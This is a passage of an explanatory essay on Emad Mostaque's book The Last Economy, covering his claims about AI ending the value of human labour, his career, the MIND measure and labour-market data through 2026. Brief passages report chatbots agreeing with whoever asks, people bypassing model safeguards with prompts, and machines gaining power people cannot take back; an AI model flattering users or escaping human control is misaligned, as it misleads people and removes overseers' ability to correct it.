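# The Last Economy: Emad Mostaque's book and the economic thesis of Intelligent Internet

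## The book, its author and who has responded to it

*The Last Economy: A Guide to the Age of Intelligent Economics* is a 2025 book by Emad Mostaque, a British-Bangladeshi former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI and now runs another company, Intelligent Internet. Mostaque argues that artificial intelligence will soon do most mental work better and more cheaply than people can, that wages will then no longer support most households, and that existing economics has no good account of such a world. He calls the shift from scarce human intelligence to cheap machine intelligence the Intelligence Inversion. He also proposes remedies, including a new measure of economic health, new money and a personal AI for everyone. His company is developing several of these, so the book also makes a case for what the company wants to build.

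Factors of production are the inputs an economy needs to make things, traditionally land, labour and capital (tools, buildings and machines). Mostaque adds intelligence to the list. Uzwyshyn, who compares the book with older schools of economics in the essay *The Last Economist*, takes the book's central thesis to be that intelligence is the fourth and last factor.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of something. One more hour from a lawyer costs an hour's pay, while one more draft contract from an AI model costs only a little in computer time. Competition tends to push prices down towards marginal cost, so cheap AI could threaten the pay of people who do mental work.

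Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a given period, so a free lesson from an AI tutor adds almost nothing to it, even if it replaces a lesson that cost £50. Mostaque builds on this in the Abundance Trap, his claim that an economy built on scarcity will record cheap intelligence as a loss. His examples in Intelligent Internet's launch post, also titled *The Last Economy*, are free education and preventive health care, where official figures would show shrinking industries while people got more of what they wanted.

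### How the book proceeds

The introduction, *The Thousand-Day Window*, opens with Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot who in 1492 defended copying manuscripts by hand against the printing press. Mostaque puts the reader in the abbot's place, with much less time to adjust. He estimates that people have roughly a thousand days, perhaps 800 or perhaps 1,200, to shape the next economic system. He means that the change becomes irreversible at about that point, as when heated water boils, not that everything collapses on a certain date.

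After that he sees only three stable outcomes. Under Digital Feudalism, which he regards as the default, a few corporations control AI and everyone else lives on a basic income. In the Great Fragmentation, each country builds its own AI, guards its data and trusts no other country. In Human Symbiosis, the future he wants, AI is a common resource that supports human purposes. In the introduction he compares the three to electron orbitals, the only patterns in which an electron can settle, but he does not explain there why an economy should have exactly three.

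He calls the book an engineering manual for that third future and divides it into five stages:

1. **Demolition.** Mostaque attacks the assumptions of conventional economics. According to the podcast episode *Intelligence Inversion* (2025), he lists seven "Fatal Lies", among them that scarcity is fundamental and that human labour has value.
2. **The new physics.** Here he sets out Intelligence Theory, his general theory that systems last when they predict their surroundings accurately and cheaply.
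3. **Architecture.** He derives from the theory the structures that a healthy economy should have.
4. **Blueprint.** This stage holds the practical proposals.
5. **Human transition.** The last stage is a personal and philosophical guide to living through the change.

Intelligent Internet offers Mostaque's *The Last Economy* (2025) free online and sells printed copies. Goodreads also lists a 239-page Kindle edition.

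### Mostaque's career

Mostaque studied at Oxford and managed hedge fund money for 13 years, according to the promotional biography in AbeBooks' *Emad Mostaque*. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, he told Liron Shapira that he came to AI about fifteen years ago, after doctors diagnosed his son with severe autism. He formed a team that used early language software to look for possible causes and for existing drugs that might help. In 2020 he launched a similar effort on COVID-19 at Stanford. He says AI laboratories promised him models for it and almost none delivered, which persuaded him that the world needed open equivalents.

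The result was Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion in 2022. The model turns a written description into a picture, and anyone could download and run it. Mostaque says the company's open models have been downloaded about 300 million times.

Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024, and accounts of the reasons differ. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, reported that the resignation followed a revolt by investors and an exodus of staff. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, described how his relations with two of those investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, had soured within months. Mostaque told Shapira that he had come to expect AI to take over nearly all mental work, and wanted to leave media to others and build AI for the public.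 Both explanations may be true, though the trouble with investors better explains the timing.

In June 2023 Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his education, the origins of Stable Diffusion and his links to bodies such as the United Nations. PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023) summarises the accusations and notes that Mostaque published a rebuttal. A month later Mollman (2023), in *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*, reported a lawsuit by the co-founder, Cyrus Hodes, who alleged that Mostaque had deceived him into selling a 15% share of Stability AI for $100.

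This matters for judging the thousand-day figure, because Mostaque presents it as a professional estimate and, in the introduction, repeatedly appeals to what he has seen as an insider in finance and AI. None of this bears on whether Intelligence Theory is right, since a reader can check a theory without trusting its author.

### Intelligent Internet and the order of publication

Intelligent Internet makes open-source AI software, and its parent company is L42 Ltd, according to IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*. Intelligent Internet opened its X account in April 2024, the month after Mostaque left Stability AI, and its first releases came in March 2025. Its main product is II-Agent, an assistant that carries out research and programming tasks. The company also offers medical models, search models and public datasets.

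So far the company has mostly built on other companies' models. It designed the first II-Agent around Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made its medical model by further training a version of Alibaba's open Qwen3. Its II-Agent chat service lets users choose between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to the announcement on Intelligent Internet's blog. This is consistent with Mostaque's pitch to Shapira for a complete open stack of software for states, communities and individuals, with the company training its own models only "if needed". But it means that the independence from large AI companies he promises users is, for now, mostly an aim.

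In October 2025 Mostaque and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, meant to advise governments on policy. Mostaque later told Shapira that dozens of nations had lined up to use it. In spring 2026 the company also moved into physics, with an AI system called Logos and papers on special relativity and the cosmological constant.

The writings appeared in this order:

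| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | *Symbioism* | The philosophy behind the project |
| July 24, 2025 | *Master Plan* and the whitepaper | The company's goals; the design of its currency and network |
| August 22, 2025 | *The Last Economy* | The economic argument, for general readers |
| May 2026 | *Intelligent Economics* (35 pages) | A formal version of the economic theory |
| June 2026 | *Personhood in the Intelligence Age* (45 pages) | Who counts as a person |
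| June 2026 | *The Last Court* (45 pages) | Law |
| June 2026 | *The Last Republic* (54 pages) | Politics and the state |

Mostaque's *Master Plan* sets out four steps: create a "Bitcoin for the Intelligence Age", use it to give every person an AI they control, let those AIs help society coordinate, and base them on open, checkable knowledge. The *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* turns this into a technical design. Rogers (2025) reported the release that morning in *Why Sovereign AI Feels Like Rooftop Solar*, a newsletter of July 24. The currency plan was therefore public a month before the book that gives the economic case for it. Mostaque has a stake in one of the book's main recommendations, though that does not count against the economics.

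The launch post promised that formal proofs, empirical findings and open-source code would follow in stages. *Intelligent Economics* (Mostaque, 2026) supplies derivations, and Mostaque describes it as the formal core of the book's larger argument. It is one of four 2026 papers that he groups under the title *Common Wealth* and presents as a unified theory of society. The other three are about personhood, law and politics. He argues that personhood depends on origin, never on ability, so an artificial mind would not qualify however capable it became. In the papers on law and politics, he warns that machines could end up with power that people cannot take back, precisely because they judge or govern better than people do.

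It is unclear whether a revised edition of the book appeared in 2026. The best evidence for one is the reference list of *Intelligent Economics*, where Mostaque dates the book to 2026 and gives its subtitle as "Intelligence, Value, and the Thousand-Day Window". Amazon also has a second listing for the book, but 9Natree's *[Review] The Last Economy* (2026), an audio summary from September that links to this listing, uses the original title and subtitle and does not mention a revision. The second listing may be for another format, since a bookseller's page for the paperback of *The Last Economy* shows a 2025 hardcover with its own ISBN. Intelligent Internet does not seem to have announced a new edition. Mostaque was most likely citing a version he had planned or retitled, and only the August 2025 text is certain to have been published.

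### His view of AI risk

Besides jobs, Mostaque worries that AI could lead to a catastrophe such as human extinction. When Shapira asked for his "P(Doom)", slang for the probability of such an outcome, he answered 50%. He said he had held that view for a couple of years, and he gave the same figure again in the May 13, 2026 interview *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*.

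His reasons concern how developers train AI and where people use it. He says developers give models something like schooling, but nothing like the home life in which children pick up values. A model can take on a cruel character as easily as a kind one, and outsiders quickly find prompts that bypass new models' safeguards. Institutions are handing critical work to these systems, increasingly to groups of them acting together. He also thinks the world already has enough computing power for superhuman AI, in which case a halt to building data centres would come too late.

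Mostaque calls the possible outcomes "very binary": either AI solves most of the world's problems or things end very badly. Two outcomes need not be equally likely, so his 50% estimate is best read as meaning that he is gravely worried and very unsure. It is much higher than the 10 or 20% he attributes to most people in AI.

Mostaque has had this worry since at least 2023. That year, while still running Stability AI, he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments, and later the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told Shapira that he had also simply needed a break. He now proposes spreading AI widely, through an open policy system for governments and a personal AI for every citizen, which he thinks would improve the odds of survival. An obvious objection is that open models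 also reach people who would misuse them.

The book is mainly about the economic danger, which Mostaque expects first. In the introduction he predicts that a "socio-economic Singularity", a breakdown of money, work and meaning, will come long before machines surpass people in every respect.

### Reception

Most of the public discussion of the book has taken place on podcasts, usually with sympathetic hosts. Tom Bilyeu interviewed Mostaque for Impact Theory in September 2025 and told listeners that his guest had the credibility to back up his claims, according to the transcript at The Singju Post. Nathan Labenz followed on September 28 with a conversation of more than two hours, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs* (2025). Labenz calls Mostaque one of his favourite thinkers on AI, but admits in his introduction that "these are underdog ideas". He also challenged Mostaque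 to explain why some capable people, such as the economist Tyler Cowen, expect AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Shapira's interview spends more time on extinction than the others do. Mostaque was also a guest on The Next Big Idea, a podcast about new books.

Bloggers disagree about the book. *My Notes from The Last Economy* calls it a masterpiece, "however controversial". *Artificial Intelligence*, a review on the blog The Seneca Effect, praises the Trithemius story but objects that AI cannot override physical laws. The training company Mindstone hosts a talk, *1,000 Days to Rethink Everything*, that it describes as a challenge to the book.

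Ordinary readers have rated the book highly. Goodreads' *The Last Economy Quotes* shows an average of 4.40 out of 5 from 208 ratings, with 48 reviews, and SoBrief's *The Last Economy* shows 4.23 from 326 ratings. Neither page gives a date for its figures.

These averages probably overstate how well the book was received. Eight of the first 19 written reviews on its Goodreads page come from accounts with no other reviews. All eight are favourable and date from September 2025, as expected if many early readers already followed Mostaque. Frequent reviewers were more divided. Vijay Chengappa, with more than 500 reviews, calls the book seminal. Ferhat Elmas, with more than 800, finds a few sharp ideas but no evidence for the timeline, and thinks the prescriptions are vague. Wim Otte, writing in Dutch, praises the way Mostaque builds everything from one idea, but doubts that governments and large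 companies would let his experiments succeed.

Academic economists are missing from this list. A web search found no reviews of the book by named economists, although it did not cover scholarly databases or newspaper archives. This is a serious gap for a book that its author presents as a unified theory of economics. In the launch post, Mostaque invited readers to test the theory with GPT-5, Claude, Grok or any other AI they liked. That is a weak substitute for expert review, because chatbots often agree with the person asking, and an economist who knows the earlier literature can better judge which parts of the theory are new.

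## Will AI make human work worthless within a thousand days?

Mostaque claims that machines will end the economic value of human labour, and that people have about a thousand days to influence what comes next. He could be right about labour even if he is wrong about the deadline, and his case on labour is much stronger.

### The four inversions

He sets out that case in the book's first chapter, *The Intelligence Inversion*. By an inversion he means a change in the main source of economic value, and he counts four in ten thousand years:

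1. **Land to labour, from about 1750.** Steam power and factories made a merchant without land more powerful than a king with fertile fields.
2. **Labour to capital, after the invention of the transistor in 1947.** His example is Ford's River Rouge plant. By his figures it had 100,000 workers in 1930 and 6,000 in 1990, when it made more cars.
3. **Capital to networks, around 2000.** Kodak employed 170,000 people in 1998. Instagram had thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012.
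4. **Intelligence, from the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.** Thinking had always been a form of labour. Now it is also a form of capital, which its owners can copy.

Mostaque argues that in earlier economic shifts people could move to other work, first from the land into factories and then into offices. This time, he says, there is "nowhere left to pivot", because of what he calls the Metabolic Rift. Human workers need food, rest and shelter, while machines need only electricity, so a machine that thinks as well as a person can do the same work for less than the person needs to live on.

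Mostaque rejects the usual suggestions for what work people might move into next. He says creative work is not safe because an AI-generated song has topped the streaming charts, and care work is not safe because patients in blind studies preferred AI therapists. He also says AI systems already train other AI systems. He does not name the song or the studies. The book's glossary, *A Lexicon of Intelligent Economics*, lists some roles that he thinks machines cannot take over, such as "Relationship Weavers" and "Meaning Makers". But he places them in a "post-economic world", so he presumably does not expect them to pay a wage.

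The history is the weakest part of this argument. The decline of the River Rouge plant cannot support Mostaque's claim that the 94,000 people missing from it found no jobs at all. The decline happened over sixty years, which is longer than a career, and total US employment more than doubled in that time.

His price example is better. In early 2023 a typical American writer earned about $35 an hour, and that March GPT-4 could produce a 750-word draft for about six cents. If the writer needs an hour for the same draft, GPT-4 is nearly 600 times cheaper. But a writer's hours may also include research, checking and dealing with an editor. The price gap has existed since March 2023, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has kept growing, so cheap drafts are evidently not enough to make employers lay people off.

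### Cost and capability

In section 6 of *Intelligent Economics*, his 2026 paper, Mostaque makes room for this by counting ability as well as cost. He treats a person and a humanoid robot as two versions of the same thing, differing only in numbers. Slightly simplified, the surplus that either one creates on a task is

Π = E[V] − (c + τ × I)

where E[V] is the value the worker can expect to produce, c is a fixed cost, I is the information the worker has to process, and τ is the price of processing it, including energy. People lose a task when their own Π falls below zero. This can happen because a machine does the task better or because it does it more cheaply, and the two need not come together.

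Mostaque uses the formula to predict the order in which machines will replace human work. Routine mental work would go first, since machines already do it at least as well and for less money. Physical work would last longer, because robots are still expensive and clumsy. He expects their cost to fall before their dexterity catches up, so for a time employers would keep people only for their dexterity, and the manual jobs that require the most of it would be the last to go.

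The machine's figures in this comparison keep improving, while the human ones are fixed by biology. Mostaque supports this by noting that a brain needs about twenty watts however well its owner trains. But twenty watts is about half a kilowatt-hour a day, which would cost a few cents from the grid. People are expensive because of rent, food and everything else they need, so the Metabolic Rift is better understood as a point about the cost of living than about energy.

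He concedes that the equation does not predict whether or how fast machines will overtake people at a given task, so the paper does not support the thousand-day figure. He also leaves one possible exception, work whose value depends on who does it. A congregation may want a human priest however well a machine preaches. He thinks there is only as much of this work as the community insists on, which could be none.

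In a standard economic framework, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide the effect of automation into displacement, where machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, where new tasks for people appear. Mostaque adopts this division and argues that reinstatement must eventually fail because it depends on a shrinking set of tasks that people do better than machines. His conclusion follows if machines come to surpass people at everything, but not if they stall on some important group of tasks.

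### Can a worker's value be negative?

In the book, Mostaque goes further and writes that a human's economic value is negative for a growing majority of cognitive tasks. He bases this on the full cost of an employee, including salary, office space, management and sick days, compared with the small cost of running an AI. According to The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), he gave Tom Bilyeu a different reason in September 2025, saying that a person working among AIs would be the weakest member of the team and would make it perform worse.

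The paper contains two more versions of Π. At the start, Mostaque defines it as the profitability of human labour relative to its closest machine substitute, but in section 6 he defines it as value minus cost. If a worker costs $30 an hour and produces $40 of value, and a machine does the same work for $1, Π is minus $29 under the first definition and $10 under the second. Competition would then push the price of the work towards $1, and the employer would lose money at the old wage, but the wage could also fall.

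How far it could fall is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an hour of computing costs $2, and that people and computers can both make designs or write reports:

| | Designs per hour | Reports per hour | Reports given up for each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The computer is far better at both, but it gives up five reports for every design, while the person gives up only two, so it makes sense for the person to design. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is their usual reason for thinking that people will always have something useful to do. But the computer produces a design for 10 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents for an hour of designing, or 4 cents for an hour of writing reports.

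Mostaque replies that comparative advantage only divides up work among people and machines that already create a surplus, and cannot make a loss-making worker profitable. This is true but incomplete, because it treats the cost of a person as fixed. People have to eat whether or not they work, so their food is not a cost of working an extra hour, and earning 10 cents is still better than earning nothing. But an employer would have to provide a desk, a software licence and some of a manager's time, which would cost far more than 10 cents an hour, so even an unpaid worker could lose the firm money. The "weakest member" version could also be literally true if a person slows a team of AIs down or adds mistakes. However, that would apply only to particular teams, and in the interview Mostaque supports it only with an analogy to the least intelligent person in a group.

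"Negative" is therefore too strong as a general claim, since people could still work for themselves or for each other. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on it, because nobody can live on a positive wage of 10 cents an hour.

Restrepo reaches a similar result in a 2025 model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Computers take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though some less essential work may stay with people. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. That share can fall without pay cuts, since it would drop by 99% if output grew a hundredfold while pay stayed the same. Whether people end up poor depends on what computing costs and who owns it.

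### Do physical limits protect wages?

The 10-cent ceiling comes entirely from the $2 hourly price of computing. If computing cost $400 an hour, the same hour of design work would be worth $20. Shortages of energy or materials could therefore greatly affect wages.

Ugo Bardi's review on The Seneca Effect, *Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about such shortages. Bardi complains that Mostaque dismisses scarcity, and he finds nothing in the book about limits on energy, copper, lithium or cooling water. He also identifies a serious error in Mostaque's claim that a modern chip uses trillions of times less energy per logical operation than a human brain. Bardi estimates that the brain uses about ten femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule) per signal between nerve cells, an efficiency that most AI hardware does not match. A chip trillions of times better would use roughly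 100,000 times less energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum that physics allows for erasing one bit of information.

The 2026 paper is better on both points. In it, Mostaque derives the Landauer limit and treats it as a minimum for the cost of machines, which rules out the book's figure for chips. He also says that energy becomes the next great constraint once thinking and physical action are cheap, and that power and cooling are already starting to hold back the most advanced computing. A new energy constraint is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that there can be no fifth inversion because nothing is left to invert.

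Bardi is right about the physics, but physical limits would protect workers less than the objection might suggest. In the example, computing would have to become 200 times more expensive before the designer earned $20 an hour. Physical limits could well delay the change by years, which is a serious problem for a forecast measured in days. They would protect wages permanently only if computing stayed very expensive.

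### When does the window close?

Mostaque doesn't say when the thousand days began. In the introduction on Intelligent Internet's site, he says only that the countdown had already started when the reader opened the book. If they began on August 22, 2025, when the book came out, day 1,000 is May 18, 2028, and his range of 800 to 1,200 days runs from October 31, 2027 to December 4, 2028. On that count, 470 days had passed by December 5, 2026.

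Mostaque attributes the estimate to watching the curves of AI capability, cost and adoption, but shows no calculation. The number may have a simpler origin. He told Bilyeu in their interview that ChatGPT had appeared about a thousand days earlier, and that this was why he asked what the next thousand would bring. The book came out 996 days after ChatGPT. Looking as far ahead as one has just looked back is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't measure how soon human work will lose its value.

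It is also unclear what Mostaque predicts will happen by 2028. Bilyeu told his audience that AI would make the whole structure of the economy obsolete within 1,000 days. In the introduction, Mostaque writes of "a deadline for meaningful choice", and in the lexicon he calls the 1,000 days a "metaphorical and practical timeline". This wording makes the prediction hard to disprove, because even if people still had jobs in June 2028, he could say that the time for important choices had passed.

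The interview contains firmer predictions, and the dates for some have passed. Mostaque said that in about six months AI would do a better job than people in almost all work done through a keyboard, video and mouse, and that in a year every knowledge company would be asking whether it still needed its human staff. Those periods ended in March and September 2026. Whatever AI could do by then, employers had not started to replace people on that scale. Mostaque also said that the effects would take time and then arrive "all at once". He may be right, but this means that stable employment figures cannot be evidence against his prediction until very late.

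The technology writer Daniel Miessler agreed with 90 to 95% of the interview with Mostaque and urged readers to watch it within 72 hours. But in *Emad Mostaque on the End of Capitalism*, Miessler (2025) found Mostaque's timelines too short, and added that his own were already very short. Miessler later learned of the questions about Mostaque's past and decided that they did not affect the argument.

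### Jobs and pay so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Mostaque cited the first version of the study to Bilyeu. The researchers used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, for firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then compared employment across groups and ages.

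They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

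The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI as an aid. Base pay has hardly changed.

That pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But they do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker version of the pattern. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, notes that other researchers have found similar effects in the US and the UK, starting in 2022. ChatGPT only came out in November of that year, so something else probably contributed at first.

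The wider American job market is sluggish but shows no mass displacement. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 although employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the labour market, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. Low immigration partly explains the weak hiring. The economist Dean Baker calculates that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment steady, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

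Labour's share of income fits Mostaque's story better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Workers could receive less than half of that income for 2026 as a whole, which would make it the only such year since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

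Most of this decline came before generative AI. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and GDN Online cites weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad as causes. The decline is also slow. In the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that rate, it would still be about 51% in May 2028.

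Two of the book's claims about employment are poorly supported. Mostaque writes that the revenues of S&P 500 companies keep rising while their employee counts fall, but he gives no figures. Headcount grew at the firms in the ADP sample, which leans towards large employers, though it is not the S&P 500 and includes only firms that survived. He also writes that AI now diagnoses many cancers better than radiologists, who earn $400,000 a year, but he names no study. Even if this is right, reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. He was more careful with Bilyeu, saying that such a career was almost gone "for the diagnostician part".

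Many economists take the general danger seriously. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a statement called "We Must Act Now", which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. The statement makes Mostaque's concern look less eccentric than it did when the book came out, though one can share that concern without accepting his deadline.

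### What would settle the matter

If AI is making human thought worthless, the gap that now affects people in their early twenties should spread to people in their forties, and it should affect pay as well as hiring. The labour share should also start to fall several times faster than it has since 2001. If prospects for experienced workers in exposed jobs are still improving in 2028, the short timeline will be very hard to defend. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times could give better evidence on causes, but such comparisons are difficult because firms choose when to adopt.

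Researchers could test the claim about negative value sooner by giving the same projects to teams of AI agents with and without a human member and comparing the results after subtracting all costs except the human's wage. If the teams without people reliably did better across most office work, Mostaque's claim would be literally true. Only Mostaque can make the thousand-day window testable, by listing the choices he expects to be closed by 2028 and explaining how to tell whether they have closed.

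## A new theory of economics and a replacement for GDP

If AI does push wages down, governments will need to know whether people are becoming better or worse off. Mostaque thinks they will get the wrong answer from GDP, and he proposes a new measure and a general theory to justify it.

### The case against GDP

The Abundance Trap is about services that become cheap or free. Mostaque's second complaint, in the chapter *The MIND of a Civilization*, is that GDP counts the depletion of oil reserves as a gain. A country that sells its oil has more cash and less oil, but GDP counts only the cash. He is right, but economists have long known this. Simon Kuznets, who drew up early national accounts for the United States, warned Congress in 1934 that national income is a poor measure of welfare.

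The complaint about cheap services is only partly right, because statisticians separate changes in price from changes in quantity. Suppose a country buys a million lessons a year at £50 each. AI tutors then cut the price to £5, and people take four million lessons. Spending falls from £50 million to £20 million. But real GDP removes the effect of price changes. At the old price, four million lessons are worth £200 million, so the real output of lessons has quadrupled. This works only if statisticians treat a lesson from an AI as the same product as a lesson from a teacher. If they treat it as a new product, they miss most of the fall in price.

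The method also fails when the price reaches zero. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2025) points out that free digital services increasingly replace things people used to pay for. Economists can still estimate the value of these services, for example by asking people how much money they would accept to give one up for a month. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the payroll study of young workers, helped develop a measure called GDP-B that adds these benefits to ordinary GDP. So Mostaque is right about the headline figures, but economists are better able to measure abundance than he suggests.

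For now, AI is raising GDP. On November 25, 2026, the US government revised its estimate of third-quarter growth up to an annual rate of 4.3%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. Data centres and chips have prices, so GDP counts them. This doesn't refute the Abundance Trap, which would appear only once free AI services replaced paid work on a large scale.

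### Intelligence Theory

Mostaque starts from the fact that order tends to decay. A cell, a company or a country has to keep working to survive, and one that anticipates trouble needs less repair than one that only reacts. Over a long time, the survivors should mostly be good predictors. In *A Lexicon of Intelligent Economics* he calls this step the Persistence Bridge, arguing that time separates luck from competence, so anything that lasts must be efficient.

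Mostaque told Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that a system has to keep down the error in its predictions, the complexity of its model of the world, and the effort of updating that model. For a shop, these might be unsold stock, the price of its forecasting software, and the trouble of changing its orders. He acknowledged that his equations are very similar to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to reduce surprise.

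Labenz objected that a rock can sit in a quiet place for a thousand years without predicting anything. Mostaque replied that the theory covers only complex adaptive systems, whose parts interact and respond to their surroundings. That excludes the rock, but not a country that may last because mountains surround it, or a company that may last because it has a monopoly. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years while predicting very little, though Mostaque could say that their models need very few resources. If every survivor counts as having either an accurate model or one that needs few resources, survival is no evidence for the theory. A real test would measure accuracy and resource use first, and then see which systems lasted.

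Mostaque is more careful in his 2026 paper *Intelligent Economics*, where he calls the premise "an observation joined to a selection argument, not a theorem" and says it is the only empirical assumption he needs.

From the theory he derives three laws that any lasting system must obey:

- **Flow.** Value has to keep circulating, because a system that hoards stops learning.
- **Openness.** The system has to take in energy and information from outside.
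- **Resilience.** It has to keep a variety of parts and strategies, as insurance against surprises.

Resilience has the best mathematical support. Suppose a community divides its confidence among several views of the world and gives 10% to the one that turns out to be right. Whatever happens, its surprise will exceed that of a community that held only the right view by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 units. If a community holds only one view and that view is wrong, its extra surprise has no such limit. This is a good argument for keeping several forecasts, but it does not show that a country needs many industries or many species.

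Openness means different things in the book and the paper. In the book's lexicon, it concerns a system's exchange with its environment. In the paper, it means that a population must stay connected, with no group shut out of the community's shared expectations. Either condition can hold without the other. A trading nation, for example, can exclude a minority. The second condition is much closer to an ordinary moral principle, but Mostaque presents it as a requirement for survival. Many societies that excluded large groups nevertheless lasted for centuries.

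### The three flows

The book's most ambitious mathematical claim is in the chapter *The Three Flows*. Mostaque argues that all economic activity consists of exactly three kinds of flow, as a matter of mathematical necessity, and that the great schools of economics each discovered one:

- **Gradient flow** runs from high to low, as when a baker with spare bread sells to a hungry customer. He gives this to Adam Smith.
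- **Circular flow** feeds on itself, as when people share an idea and add to it. He gives this to Karl Marx, whose formula M-C-M′ describes money that buys commodities and comes back as more money.
- **Harmonic flow** follows lasting channels such as language, trust and institutions. He gives this to Friedrich Hayek.

He takes the number three from the Hodge decomposition, a theorem about splitting a flow into parts. In an example with three firms, A pays B £20, B pays C £20, and A also pays C £10.

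| Payment | Actual | Gradient part | Looping part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | £20 | £10 | £10 |
| B to C | £20 | £10 | £10 |
| A to C | £10 | £20 | −£10 |

In the gradient part, money runs downhill, as if A stood at a height of 20, B at 10 and C at 0. In the looping part, £10 goes from A to B to C and back to A, so the last entry is negative. There is only one way to split the payments like this.

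Somebody has to decide which loops enclose a solid patch of the surface and which go round a hole before the flow can have a third part. If the triangle ABC is a patch, its £10 loop is circular, which in Mostaque's scheme belongs to Marx. If the triangle is a hole, the same payments are harmonic and belong to Hayek. Some surfaces, such as a sphere, have no holes of the relevant kind and so have no harmonic flow.

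Matching the parts of the decomposition to the three thinkers does not follow from the theorem. Marx's circuit has to grow, but the decomposition describes a flow at one moment, and the £10 in the example stays £10. Language and trust are not flows, though they may affect where money goes. Harmonic flows on a network like this one always spin in loops, although Mostaque writes that they do not.

The 2026 paper adds to the problems with the book's version. In the paper, Mostaque derives only the gradient and circular parts, and says that going further would require "additional inputs", including a choice of patches. He also links circular flow to situations where one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas the book treated circular flow as positive-sum and gradient flow as zero-sum. Both works associate Marx with circular flow, but for nearly opposite reasons.

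Smith's invisible hand can be derived as a gradient flow, but this requires an economic model. Fabbri, Fiaschi and Ricci (2025), in *The invisible hand as an emergent property*, assume that firms move towards sectors with higher profits, consider only the present, and pay a cost that rises with the square of the amount they move. They show that under these assumptions the economy as a whole follows a gradient. The assumptions about firms cannot be derived from the Hodge theorem.

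### Measuring with MIND

Mostaque's replacement for GDP has four components. Material capital covers physical resources and infrastructure, Intelligence capital knowledge and skill, Network capital trust and connections, and Diversity capital the range of options a society keeps open. He multiplies them:

MIND = M × I × N × D

Because the components are multiplied, a zero in any one makes the total zero. Mostaque uses this to explain the fall of the Soviet Union, which in his account had plenty of material and knowledge but almost no trust or diversity. His favourable example is Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, spent the money on teachers and doctors, and later reversed its deforestation. He gives no scores for either country, and it is easy to judge that the Soviet Union had almost no Network capital when one already knows that it collapsed.

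*Three People in the Same City*, a story on the website of a separate MIND project, gives an imaginary city scores of 71 for Material, 34 for Intelligence, 45 for Network and 28 for Diversity. The ordinary average is 44.5. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is about 41.8, so multiplying makes little difference here. If Diversity fell to zero, the ordinary average would still be 37.5, but the geometric mean would be zero. The story gives the city an overall score of 31, which does not match the project's formula.

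Everything then depends on where zero is. Suppose researchers decide that a Diversity score of 20 is really the bottom of the scale, and stretch the rest to fit. The city's 28 becomes 10, and a 40 becomes 25. Compare the city with another that scores 40 on everything:

| | First city | Balanced city |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| Zero moved up to 20 | 32.3 | 35.6 |

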